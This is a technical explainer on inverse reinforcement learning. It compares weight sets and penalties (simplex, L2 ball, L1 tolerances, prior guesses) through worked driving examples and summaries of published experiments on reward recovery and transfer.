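Statisticians often obtain zero weights by adding a penalty λ‖w‖₁ to the error of a fitted model, as in lasso regression. A feature then gets a weight of zero if it improves the fit too little to offset the penalty, and a larger λ usually produces more zeros. On the simplex this penalty has no effect, because every weight vector has L1 norm 1 and the penalty is therefore always λ. The zeros there come from the worst-case objective. A penalty on the squared Euclidean length would have an effect, since that length ranges from 1/k for equal weights to 1 at a corner, but it would spread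 the weights out.

### Reading the 2004 driving weights

Abbeel and Ng published the weights behind the policies they selected for five driving styles. The "nice" driver avoids collisions and prefers lanes further to the right, while the "nasty" one hits as many cars as possible. Of the two right-lane drivers, one leaves the road on the right to avoid cars, and the other does so between collisions. The fifth driver stays in the middle lane and ignores other cars.

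| Style | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | −0.077 | −0.044 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 | −0.004 |
| Nasty | 0.234 | −0.110 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 | −0.006 |
| Right lane, nice | −0.106 | −0.005 | −0.057 | −0.039 | 0.093 | 0.008 |
| Right lane, nasty | 0.108 | 0.000 | −0.049 | −0.067 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Middle lane | 0.009 | −0.011 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 | −0.015 |

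Abbeel and Ng find that the weights generally make intuitive sense, but warn that their theory makes "no guarantee about any set of weights". The weight on collisions fits each driving style. It is negative for the two nice drivers, positive for the two nasty ones, and near zero for the driver who ignores other cars.

The numbers also look like a mismatch between two policies. In every row, the five position weights sum to zero, up to rounding. Differences between two policies' shares of time in the five positions must sum to zero because each policy's shares sum to 1, whereas weights that express a preference need not.

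This explains some entries that would be strange if the weights were preferences. The nasty demonstrator never left the road on either side, yet the weight is −0.110 for the left verge and only −0.006 for the right, probably because earlier policies in the run had spent more time on the left verge. The nasty right-lane driver spent 71 per cent of the time off the road on the right and 29 per cent in the right lane, but the right lane has the slightly larger weight. The reward that made driving off the road worthwhile must come from the nine weights missing from the published table, which concern other distances to the nearest car.

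Comparing the sizes of weights between rows is also risky. The six weights for the middle-lane style have a Euclidean length of almost exactly 1, while those for the nice style have a length of 0.09. So the collision weights of 0.234 for the nasty style and −0.077 for the nice style do not show that the nasty driver cares three times as much about collisions as the nice one.

If the weights lie on the simplex and the collision feature is higher when there is no contact, the reward cannot express the nasty style, because no nonnegative weight on that feature rewards hitting a car. This is useful if the designer wants a safe car, but it prevents the method from imitating or describing a driver who prefers to hit cars. Adding the negated feature allows the method to do both.

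### Choosing one reward among many

The simplex excludes the zero reward, but it can still contain a reward that makes all policies equally good. In the grid experiments with 64 regions, a weight of 1/64 on every region does this by giving every state the same reward. This weight vector is therefore always among the minimax weights, alongside the true ones.

Kim and colleagues run into the same problem when they give every state-action pair its own reward. They require these rewards to be nonnegative and to sum to 1. Each demonstrator has a declared upper limit on its shortfall, and a reward is feasible if every demonstrator stays within its limit. Adding demonstrators can only shrink the feasible set, but no demonstration can remove the constant reward, because it makes every demonstrator optimal.

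They therefore choose a feasible reward that maximizes the difference between the demonstrators' average return and the return of a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse. The baseline can be random behaviour or, for a language model, the model before fine-tuning. The constant reward gives a difference of zero, so they would choose it only if no feasible reward gave a positive difference.

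In the small driving problem, the rewards depend on the declared limit. Suppose the demonstrator drives as C two thirds of the time and stands still as D one third of the time, and the baseline picks among the five styles at random. If the designer declares the demonstrator optimal, the rule assigns a reward of ½ to both C and D, so blocking the lane earns as much as driving well. With a permitted shortfall of 0.1 per step, the rewards become 0.65 for C and 0.35 for D, and a planner picks C. It picks C only because the demonstrator does C more often, and it would pick D if the proportions were reversed.

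Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 20 × 20 grids with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. In one test, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one, so adding demonstrators covered more portals but did not make the individual demonstrations any better. Kim and colleagues compared the rule with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the demonstrator chooses better behaviour exponentially more often and fits the reward by maximum likelihood. The scores measure how far the truly optimal policy falls short under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 maps.

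| Test | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One portal each | Feasible set with selection rule | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Increasingly skilled demonstrators | Feasible set with selection rule | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled demonstrators | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

Maximum entropy hardly improves in the first test because it gives high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, and each of them misses 19 of the 20 portals. The feasible-set method can combine what each demonstrator does well.

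However, a constant reward would get a perfect score of 0 on this measure, because it makes every policy optimal, including the true optimum. A low score therefore shows that the reward is consistent with good behaviour, but not that a planner using it would behave well.

The language-model test is better in this respect. Five demonstrators solved arithmetic problems with calculator tools, and each could use only one of the five tools correctly. Kim and colleagues then checked how often the learned model gave a higher reward to a correct answer than to a nearly correct one. Their method's score rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five, while maximum entropy averaged 0.323, below the 0.5 that a constant reward would score.

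Another way to choose among rewards that all fit is to average them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, distinguish three options: picking any one and hoping it is right, guarding against the worst, or minimizing the average loss over all of them. The third option amounts to planning with the average reward, or centroid, as with any average over possible weights.

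The average depends on how one bounds the set. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards in the box, where every entry lies between −1 and 1, favours some policies before any data arrive, because those policies are optimal for a larger share of the box. They instead bound the optimal values and the losses from suboptimal actions, which gives every deterministic policy an equal share of the set.

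For a deterministic, optimal demonstrator, the centroid assigns a reward of 1 to the demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 to every other action there. In unvisited states, the algorithm assigns every action the same reward, 1 divided by the number of actions. Planning with this reward in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal under the true reward.

The result is less convincing in a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli reversed the arrow actions in a 10 × 10 grid, so that the "left" action moved the agent right. The planner repeated the demonstrated actions as far as possible in the states the demonstrator had visited, even though those actions now had different effects. If the demonstrator had been heading for a particular cell, this reward wouldn't express that goal, though a reward on properties of the cells could.

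### Reusing weights in a new environment

The main practical reason to want weights is that they can be reused. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe an example from the parking-lot project of Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues. A driver demonstrates on one parking lot, the algorithm finds weights for terms such as smoothness and distance to obstacles, and the planner then applies those weights to the map of a different lot. The first condition for reuse is that the terms mean the same thing in both lots, as they do here.

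Even a perfect demonstrator's behavior may not narrow the weights enough to choose correctly when new options appear. Suppose a driver always drives as C, which fits any speed weight from ⅓ to ⅔ exactly, and the true weight is 0.4. A wider road then allows a new style G with feature expectations (4.8, 1). Under the true weights, C has value 3 and G has value 2.52. A designer who recovered a speed weight of 0.6 would expect 3.28 from G and choose it, losing 0.48 in true value.

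Lazzati and Metelli's three responses lead to different choices here. Picking any weight that fits may lead to G, which could lose up to 0.73. Averaging the range gives a speed weight of ½ and leads to C, which could lose up to 0.53. Guarding against the worst case leads to a mixture of about 58 per cent C and 42 per cent G, which loses at most 0.31 on average. One more demonstration, on the new road, would help more than any of these responses. If the driver still chooses C there, the speed weight is at most 0.53.

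*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for this kind of transfer, for linear rewards with weights in an L2 ball. It assumes that the demonstrator randomizes in a known way, choosing better actions more often. The frequencies of its choices then give more information about the weights than an optimal driver's single choice would. Some directions in weight space still can't be inferred. For example, demonstrations on roads without pedestrians give no information about the weight on pedestrians.

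Their bound on the loss in a new environment is the sum of a term inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations and a bias from the directions that no training environment reveals. More demonstrations in the same environments don't reduce the bias. It is proportional to the square of the ball's radius and to how strongly the best behaviour in the new environment depends on the unrevealed directions, so it is zero if that behaviour doesn't depend on them. The radius only sets the scale when the goal is to match a demonstrator, but here it limits how wrong the weights can be in those directions.

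Villin and colleagues tested transfer on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The table gives 100 times the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations. The ten training environments differ from one another by similar amounts in the first column and by varying amounts in the second.

| Method | Evenly diverse | Unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, most informative environments chosen | 2.9 | 12.6 |
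| Learned reward, environments in rotation | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Learned reward, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

With a single training environment, the learned reward transferred worse than a plain copy of the demonstrator's actions. It transferred better only when training used several different environments. But the test used one feature per state and per action, which built in very little prior knowledge. A reward based on a short list of meaningful features has fewer weights to learn and should transfer more easily, provided the list omits nothing important.

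The extra environments need not be good places to perform the task. In a second experiment, the method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator then wandered at random, which showed that all the cells it could reach were equally rewarding.

Two detailed reward functions that are equivalent under one set of transition probabilities can also lead to different behaviour under another. Suppose each state has a number attached, and the reward for an action increases by the current state's number minus γ times the expected number of the next state. Over a whole run these terms cancel, except for the starting state's number, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. But the expectation uses the old transition probabilities, so the terms no longer cancel under new ones. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026)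 therefore require a normalization before any transfer, such as fixing the average reward in each state under some reference policy. The designer cannot tell from the demonstrations which normalization is right, so has to justify the choice separately.

Hao and colleagues also study how estimation errors carry over to a new environment. If one estimates the reward first and then plans with it, part of the error in the new environment is proportional to the error left over from the first step. Solving the equations for both environments together removes this part, but sampling errors from both remain.

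Before reusing weights, a designer can collect the weight vectors under which the demonstrator's shortfall is close to the minimum, and plan in the new environment with several that are far apart. If the resulting policies are much the same, the remaining ambiguity is probably harmless there. If they differ, as with C and G, the next demonstration should come from an environment where the driver has to choose between them. If even the smallest shortfall is large, as for the mediocre demonstrator, similar policies are not enough to justify reusing the weights, because none of the weights explains the behaviour.

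## Weight sets for partial knowledge of the reward

The L2 ball suits a designer who knows none of the signs of the reward weights, and the simplex suits one who knows all the signs but nothing about the sizes. Most designers know something between these two cases, or slightly more than the signs. They may be unsure of the sign of one feature's weight, have a few candidate reward functions, or have a rough numerical guess of the weights. They can build this knowledge into the weight set or into a penalty on the weights.

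### Known signs with a Euclidean limit

Route planning for outdoor robots gives a practical reason to restrict weights to one sign and also limit their Euclidean length. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) learn the cost of crossing different kinds of ground from example routes. The shortest-path algorithm A* then uses these costs to plan. It requires every step to have a positive cost, because otherwise a route could keep lowering its total cost by going in circles. If the features are nonnegative, restricting the signs of the weights can enforce this. After each update, the method sets any weight with the wrong sign to 0, which gives the nearest allowed vector. It controls the size of the weights with a penalty on their squared length.

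The sign restriction here is a requirement of the planner and doesn't reflect any knowledge of what drivers like, but it still allows for different preferences. Ratliff and colleagues gave the planner a single example route along a road in one test and a single route hidden among trees in another. On a new part of the map, the planner followed the road in the first test and kept to the trees in the second.

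A similar change adapts the projection method to nonnegative weights. The planner receives only the positive entries of the mismatch μ_E − μ̄, which correspond to the features on which the current mixture falls short. With the mediocre demonstrator at (2, 2), a run that starts from A puts all the weight on safety, so the planner returns B. The first point on the line from A to B with no shortfall is ⅔A + ⅓B, at (3, 2), and the method can stop there. The ordinary version continued to 0.4A + 0.4B + 0.2D, which includes standstill (D).

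If the method starts from D, the planner returns C, and the method can stop at ⅔C + ⅓D, which only matches the demonstrator. This weight set doesn't reward improvement, so a designer who uses it should add a second stage, as with LPAL. Maximizing the sum of the margins without allowing any shortfall leads to C from either start.

### One sign in doubt

Suppose the designer is sure that speed is good but doesn't know whether the weight on safety should be positive or negative, perhaps because the safety feature measures the gap to the car ahead. The list of features becomes speed, safety and negated safety. The simplex on this list is a triangle in the space of the original two weights, with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The score is the smallest of d₁, d₂ and −d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the margins for speed and safety.

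Against the mediocre demonstrator, v* is 0 and, as before, the best policies have a safety expectation of 2 and a speed expectation from 2 to 3.5. The second stage selects the one with the highest speed expectation, because the two safety margins cancel in the sum. The solution is ½A + ½C, at (3.5, 2). Its advantage over the demonstrator is 1.5 times the speed weight, whatever the safety weight. This advantage can't be negative, but it can be 0, because the speed weight can be 0.

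Even the second stage cannot improve on the fast demonstrator at (4, 0.5). The apprentice must keep expectations of 4 for speed and 0.5 for safety, so it copies the demonstrator with ½A + ½F. On the original simplex it could have chosen A, but the extra safety may now lower the reward.

A lower limit on a weight of known sign can restore a guaranteed gain. If the designer is confident that speed has at least a fifth of the total weight, the corners of the triangle become (1, 0), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.2, −0.8). The best policy against the mediocre demonstrator is still ½A + ½C, but v* is now 0.3. The limit removes the zero vector, which the negated copy had added to the weight set.

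LPAL needs only small changes for this. It has one line for each corner:

- B ≤ d₁
- B ≤ 0.2d₁ + 0.8d₂
- B ≤ 0.2d₁ − 0.8d₂

### Limits on single weights

A designer who knows all the signs can also narrow the simplex. If W′ is a subset of W, then for every policy the minimum of w·d over W′ is at least the minimum over W. Shrinking the set therefore never lowers the best score, v*. The guarantee still depends on the true weights being inside the set, and a smaller set is more likely to exclude them.

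v* is the demonstrator's smallest shortfall over the weight set, so shrinking the set raises v* only if it removes every minimax weight vector. For the mediocre demonstrator, the minimax weight vectors are all those with a speed weight from ⅓ to ⅔. Restricting the speed weight to between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves v* at 1, and the apprentice still drives as C. Requiring a speed weight of at least 0.8 raises v* to 1.4, and the apprentice drives as A.

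The fast demonstrator is optimal only if speed has all the weight, so any upper limit below 1 on the speed weight produces a guaranteed gain:

| Largest speed weight allowed | Apprentice | v* | Actual advantage if only speed counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, after breaking ties | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | A | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | C | 0.75 | −1 |
| 0.3 | B | 1.55 | −3 |

A mild limit does no harm here even if it is wrong. With a limit of 0.8, the apprentice is still A, which is as fast as the demonstrator. With a limit of 0.5, the apprentice slows down because the designer has declared that safety matters at least as much as speed, and if that is false, the apprentice drives worse than the demonstrator.

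With more features, if no weight may exceed 1/m, the worst-case weights put 1/m on each of the m smallest margins, so the score is the average of those margins. Then v* can be positive even if the demonstrator is unbeatable on one feature.

Syed and Schapire's fast driver shows how low the upper limit must be to guarantee a gain. This driver went at top speed and never left the road, so no policy could do better on either feature. With an upper limit of ½, those two features could still share all the weight, and v* would remain 0. An upper limit below ½ forces some weight onto collisions. MWAL's policy had fewer collisions than the driver and matched it on the other two features, so it would then have been guaranteed to do better.

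The weight set may have very many corners under such a limit, but the linear program stays small because it needs only k extra variables. It maximizes t − (s₁ + … + s_k)/m, subject to sᵢ ≥ t − dᵢ and sᵢ ≥ 0 for each feature and the usual flow constraints. At the optimum, this expression equals the average of the m smallest margins.

The weight set can also encode known bounds on the ratio between two weights. Ratliff and colleagues suggest requiring one kind of area to have at least twice the cost of another. In the highway example, requiring the safety weight to be at least twice the speed weight caps the speed weight at ⅓, which raises v* against the fast demonstrator to 1.33.

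### A few candidate reward functions

People who disagree about how to drive may find it easier to write down complete reward functions than to agree on limits on the weights. The weight set can then be the convex hull of these candidate rewards. The simplex algorithms work without modification if each candidate replaces a feature. Junca and Leiva caution in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* that finding suitable candidates is generally not trivial.

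Suppose one engineer proposes the weights (0.5, 0.5) for speed and safety. Another thinks long gaps hold up traffic and proposes (0.8, −0.2). C beats the mediocre demonstrator by 1 under the first engineer's weights and by 0.6 under the second's. The max-min policy is about 76 per cent C and 24 per cent A, with feature expectations of (3.24, 2.53). It beats the demonstrator by 0.88 under either set of weights, so v* = 0.88.

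The apprentice has a guaranteed gain even though the two engineers disagree about the sign of safety. When the designer only added a negated copy of safety, v* was 0. Here the gain is guaranteed because no average of the two candidates is the zero vector, and the demonstrator is not optimal under any of these averages.

A policy that gains at least 0.88 under both candidates also gains at least 0.88 under any average of them, so the averages need no extra constraints. The scale of each candidate matters, as it does for features, so candidates should have comparable ranges before they are added to the set.

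### A numerical guess with a penalty

Someone with a rough guess of the weights may not want to exclude anything outright. Junca and Leiva handle this with a penalty on the distance from the guess. They work with a separate cost c for each state-action pair, anywhere between −1 and 1, and a prior guess ĉ. Their method minimizes

α‖c − ĉ‖₂² + (the demonstrator's shortfall under c),

where α says how much to trust the guess. With α = 0, only the demonstrations count.

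The same idea applied to the two driving weights shows what the penalty does. With a guess ŵ, the inner minimization becomes

min over w of w·d + α‖w − ŵ‖₂².

If the limits on the individual weights don't get in the way, the minimum is at w = ŵ − d/(2α), and the score is

ŵ·d − ‖d‖₂²/(4α).

The first term is the advantage over the demonstrator, measured with the guess, and the second penalizes any departure from the demonstrator's feature expectations. A small α makes the apprentice match the demonstrator, and a very large α amounts to planning with the guess and ignoring the demonstrations.

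For the mediocre demonstrator and a guess of (0.5, 0.5), the solutions are:

| α | Apprentice's feature expectations | Recovered weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (2.25, 2.25) | (0, 0) |
| 0.5 | (2.5, 2.5) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (3, 3) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 3) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| 5 | (3, 3) | (0.4, 0.4) |

In the first three rows, the policy improves on the demonstrator, but the recovered weights are all zero and would be useless on another road. So an α large enough to produce a good policy may be too small to recover usable weights.

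The penalty also limits the damage from a bad guess. A copy of the demonstrator scores 0, so the best policy scores at least 0. Therefore w·d ≥ −α‖w − ŵ‖₂² for every allowed w, and the apprentice can be worse than the demonstrator by at most α times the squared error of the guess. For example, if the true weights are (0.2, −0.8), the squared error is 1.78. With α = 0.5, the loss can be at most 0.89. The actual loss is 0.3, half of what C would lose.

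Junca and Leiva leave the choice of α as an open problem. A cautious designer can use the inequality to cap α at the largest acceptable loss divided by the largest plausible squared error of the guess, but the inequality doesn't determine which value below that cap is best.

### The inventory experiment

Junca and Leiva tested their method on a shop that can hold up to 15 units of a product. Each period the shop orders stock and then faces random demand, averaging 10 units. The cost has three parameters, and the demonstrator acts optimally for the wrong values of two of them. With α = 0.1, the method recovered a cost for every state and action, to which they fitted the three parameters by least squares:

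| | Order cost | Holding cost | Selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 3 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Values the demonstrator acts on | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Prior guess | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Recovered values | 3.4 | 2.3 | 14.1 |

The recovered order cost and selling price are closer to the true values than the guess was, but the recovered holding cost is further away. The demonstrator keeps too little stock, as if storage were very expensive, so the demonstrations may have moved the holding cost in the wrong direction.

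The apprentice's policy is better than the costs suggest. Like the optimal policy, it refills the shop to 14 units, except at the five highest stock levels, where the apprentice orders one or two units.

In a second test, the apprentice had lower true costs than the demonstrator at every tested value of α, from 0 to 0.5. But the prior guess in this test was the true cost function, so planning with it alone would have been optimal. The result shows that poor demonstrations need not cancel the benefit of a perfect guess, though it is weak evidence about ordinary guesses. At α = 0 the guess has no influence and the exact solution copies the demonstrator, so any gain there must come from the algorithm stopping short of that solution.

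A third test measured how errors in the guess affect the recovered costs, this time with an optimal demonstrator and α = 0.1. As the errors grew from 0 to as much as 100 per cent of each parameter, the recovered costs moved further from the true costs. Even perfect demonstrations didn't correct a bad guess, as expected when many cost functions explain them equally well.

### Simplex against box

Junca and Leiva also compared the two weight sets on the inventory problem, without a prior guess. One version of their algorithm searched the simplex of weights on three basic costs, for ordering, holding and sales. The other searched the box, with a separate cost for every state-action pair. Over 10,000 iterations, the simplex weights settled faster. The two versions produced about equally good policies in small problems, but the box version's policies had lower true costs when the shop could hold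 more stock. They suggest that the box adapts more flexibly to random errors in the algorithm.

This finding applies to a particular algorithm after a fixed number of steps. Because the demonstrator was optimal and the true cost is a positive combination of the three basic costs, an exact solution with either set would also have been optimal. The difference must therefore come from the optimization. The speed comparison measured how much the solution changed from one iteration to the next, but small changes can mean slow progress towards a distant solution as well as convergence. Since no apprentice could have beaten this demonstrator, the test doesn't show which set is better when the demonstrator is poor.

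### Penalties instead of hard bounds

Replacing the L2 bound on the weights with a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖₂² in the inner minimization changes the score to −‖d‖₂²/(2λ). This is the formula for a prior guess with ŵ = 0 and α = λ/2. The best policy is still the one closest to the demonstrator in Euclidean distance, whatever the value of λ, so the penalty and the L2 ball give the same apprentice when the max-min problem is solved exactly.

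Maximum margin planning uses a squared L2 penalty differently. It looks for weights under which the demonstrated route beats every alternative by a margin that grows with the alternative's difference from the demonstration. The designer defines this difference, for instance as the number of cells on the alternative route that the demonstrator avoided. Because demonstrations are rarely perfect, the method allows violations of the margin but penalizes them. It minimizes the squared length of the weights plus the total penalty for violations.

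The margin has to depend on the policy being compared with the demonstrated one. Kolter, Abbeel and Ng (2007), in *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion*, point out that no policy can beat all policies by a fixed margin of 1, because it cannot beat itself. With a fixed margin, the exact solution would be w = 0. Scaling the margin by the difference between policies solves this problem, because the demonstrated policy has to beat itself by a margin of only 0.

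Kolter and colleagues used the squared penalty, with weights of either sign, to teach a four-legged robot to cross rough ground. A person drew one path for the robot's body and corrected 20 individual footsteps, which took about ten minutes. Each correction marks one foothold as better than the others within reach, so it restricts the weights directly, as a ranking of drives does. On harder terrain than it had trained on, the robot crossed in 35 seconds with both kinds of advice, took 46 seconds with the footstep corrections alone, and fell with the path alone. For a designer who can't demonstrate a whole task, a few local comparisons may be the most practical form of partial knowledge.

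### An L1 penalty is a tolerance on matching

Maximum entropy methods derive the weights differently, but they also need some way to limit the weights' size. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* requires the apprentice to match the demonstrator's feature expectations exactly. Many distributions over runs do this, and the method chooses the one with the highest entropy, which is the most random. The weights are the multipliers on the matching constraints.

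Exact matching is too strict when the demonstrator's averages come from a limited number of runs. It can also require infinite weights. To match the fast demonstrator, the apprentice must never use driving styles B, C or D, but a maximum entropy distribution with finite weights gives every style some probability.

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore allow a tolerance εᵢ on each feature. Let f̂ᵢ be the demonstrator's average for feature i, P the apprentice's distribution over runs, and Q the distribution under some baseline policy. The problem is to keep P as close as possible to Q, measured by relative entropy, subject to

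|E_P[fᵢ] − f̂ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for each feature i.

Each absolute value stands for two constraints. Give the constraint that feature i is not too low a multiplier aᵢ ≥ 0, and the constraint that it is not too high a multiplier bᵢ ≥ 0. Adding the multiplied constraints to the objective gives

relative entropy − Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)(E_P[fᵢ] − f̂ᵢ) − Σᵢ εᵢ(aᵢ + bᵢ).

Define the weight θᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ. The dual problem maximizes over the multipliers, so for a given θᵢ it makes aᵢ + bᵢ as small as possible. This happens when one of the two is zero, and the sum is then |θᵢ|. Minimizing over P gives each run a probability proportional to its baseline probability times exp(θ·f), where f lists the run's feature sums. What remains is to maximize

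θ·f̂ − ln Z(θ) − Σᵢ εᵢ|θᵢ|,

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Apart from a constant, the first two terms are the average log-likelihood of the demonstrated runs. The last term is an L1 penalty on the weights, and the tolerances are its coefficients.

A weight can be nonzero only if its feature is at the edge of its tolerance. Here, a zero weight means that no weight is needed to bring the feature within tolerance, whereas on the simplex it meant that the apprentice could gain more than the guaranteed minimum on the feature.

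In the driving problem, suppose that each run uses one style throughout and that the baseline picks each of the five styles equally often. The baseline averages are (2.4, 1.6). For the mediocre demonstrator, the weights are:

| Constraint on each feature | Speed weight | Safety weight |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | −0.14 | 0.12 |
| Within 0.1 in either direction | −0.10 | 0.09 |
| Within 0.4 in either direction | 0 | 0 |
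| No lower than the demonstrator | 0 | 0.15 |

The speed weight is negative in the first two rows because the demonstrator is slower than the baseline. With a slower baseline, it could have been positive. The last row drops the constraints against feature expectations being too high, so every bᵢ disappears and no weight can be negative. Assuming nonnegative weights therefore corresponds to allowing any excess on a feature but limiting the shortfall. The apprentice in this row has feature expectations of (2.32, 2), so it is slightly faster than the demonstrator and equally safe.

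Boularias and colleagues don't assume that the demonstrator is optimal. They set the tolerances εᵢ with Hoeffding's inequality, so the tolerances shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of demonstrations. Their bound on the difference in value between the apprentice and the demonstrator is Σᵢ εᵢ|θᵢ| for the learned weights θ. For other weights w, the same argument gives Σᵢ εᵢ|wᵢ|, plus any error in the estimates f̂ᵢ.

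These tolerances can be very loose. In the driving problem, each feature expectation lies between 0 and 5. At 95 per cent confidence, ten demonstrations give a tolerance of 1.9, and it takes about 230 to reduce it to 0.4. With fewer demonstrations than that, the baseline already satisfies the constraints and all the weights are zero. A designer with only a few demonstrations will usually want smaller tolerances, chosen by testing on held-out runs.

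*Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization* (Dudík, Phillips and Schapire, 2007) gives the general rule for how other tolerances correspond to other penalties. If the whole mismatch must have Euclidean length at most β, the penalty is β‖θ‖₂. If the objective instead includes the squared mismatch divided by 2α, with no fixed tolerance, the penalty is (α/2)‖θ‖₂². The norms pair up as they did for the weight sets, where an L1 limit on the weights led the apprentice to minimize its largest mismatch. Here, a limit on the largest mismatch leads to an L1 penalty on the weights.

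The choice of penalty affects how much data the method needs. With the L1 penalty, the error bound of Dudík and colleagues grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of features. With an L2 penalty, the bound need not depend on that number, as long as the feature vector has limited Euclidean length. An L1 penalty therefore suits problems with many features, only a few of which are likely to matter.

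### Both classical sets from one formula

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, bring hard limits and penalties into a single framework. They begin with a regulariser ψ, a convex function that assigns a penalty to every possible cost function c. Inverse reinforcement learning then looks for a cost function that makes the demonstrator look better than all other policies, minus the penalty ψ(c). They prove that planning with the resulting cost function gives the policy that minimizes

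ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π).

Here ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the apprentice and the demonstrator, and H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which favours randomness. The function ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ, defined by

ψ*(x) = max over c of [c·x − ψ(c)].

To impose a hard limit, let ψ be 0 for cost functions inside an allowed set and infinite outside it. The maximum is then taken over the allowed functions only, so ψ* is the largest amount by which the apprentice's cost exceeds the demonstrator's under any of them. This is the apprenticeship objective written for costs. If the allowed functions are weighted sums of the features with weights in the L2 ball, ψ* is the Euclidean mismatch. With weights in the simplex, it is the largest excess cost on any one feature.

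Softer choices of ψ give the other methods. A penalty α‖c − ĉ‖₂² has the conjugate ĉ·x + ‖x‖₂²/(4α), which is the score for a prior guess with its signs reversed. A constant ψ, which allows every cost function equally, makes the apprentice copy the demonstrator's occupancy measure exactly. This is a poor idea with limited data, because the apprentice must avoid every state and action missing from the recordings.

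The earlier conclusion that the radius of the L2 ball doesn't affect the best policy holds only without the entropy term, when doubling the radius doubles every score. Once the term is included, a larger radius gives mismatches more weight relative to randomness, so the choice of radius can change the best policy. Ho and Ermon recover the original objective by letting the size of the set grow without limit.

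They also warn that a small set of cost functions generally won't reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour unless someone has designed the features very carefully. This is a serious drawback for imitation, but it may be an advantage for a designer who wants to improve on a poor demonstrator, because the apprentice has no reason to copy faults that the set can't explain.

### Choosing a weight set

The table assumes that the feature list is complete and that the designer has put the features in sensible units.

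| What the designer knows | What to use | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| No signs, but the demonstrator is good | L2 ball, or simplex with every feature doubled | A match, with no guaranteed gain |
| No signs, many features and few demonstrations | Maximum entropy with an L1 penalty | A match within tolerance, with many zero weights |
| All signs | Simplex, with a second stage to break ties | A guaranteed gain if some policy beats the demonstrator on every feature |
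| All signs, but the planner or software needs a Euclidean limit | Nonnegative part of the L2 ball, with a second stage | No loss, and a gain only from the second stage |
| Some signs | Simplex with negated copies of the doubtful features, with a second stage | No loss, and possible gains on the features with known signs |
| Some signs, and a minimum weight for one of those features | The same set with a lower limit on that weight | A guaranteed gain if the demonstrator is not optimal for any allowed weights |
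| All signs, and limits or ratios for some weights | The part of the simplex that satisfies them | At least as large a guaranteed gain as on the simplex, if the limits are right |
| A few candidate reward functions | Their convex hull | A guaranteed gain if the demonstrator is not optimal for any average of them |
| A rough guess of all the weights | A penalty α‖w − ŵ‖₂² | A loss of at most α times the squared error of the guess |
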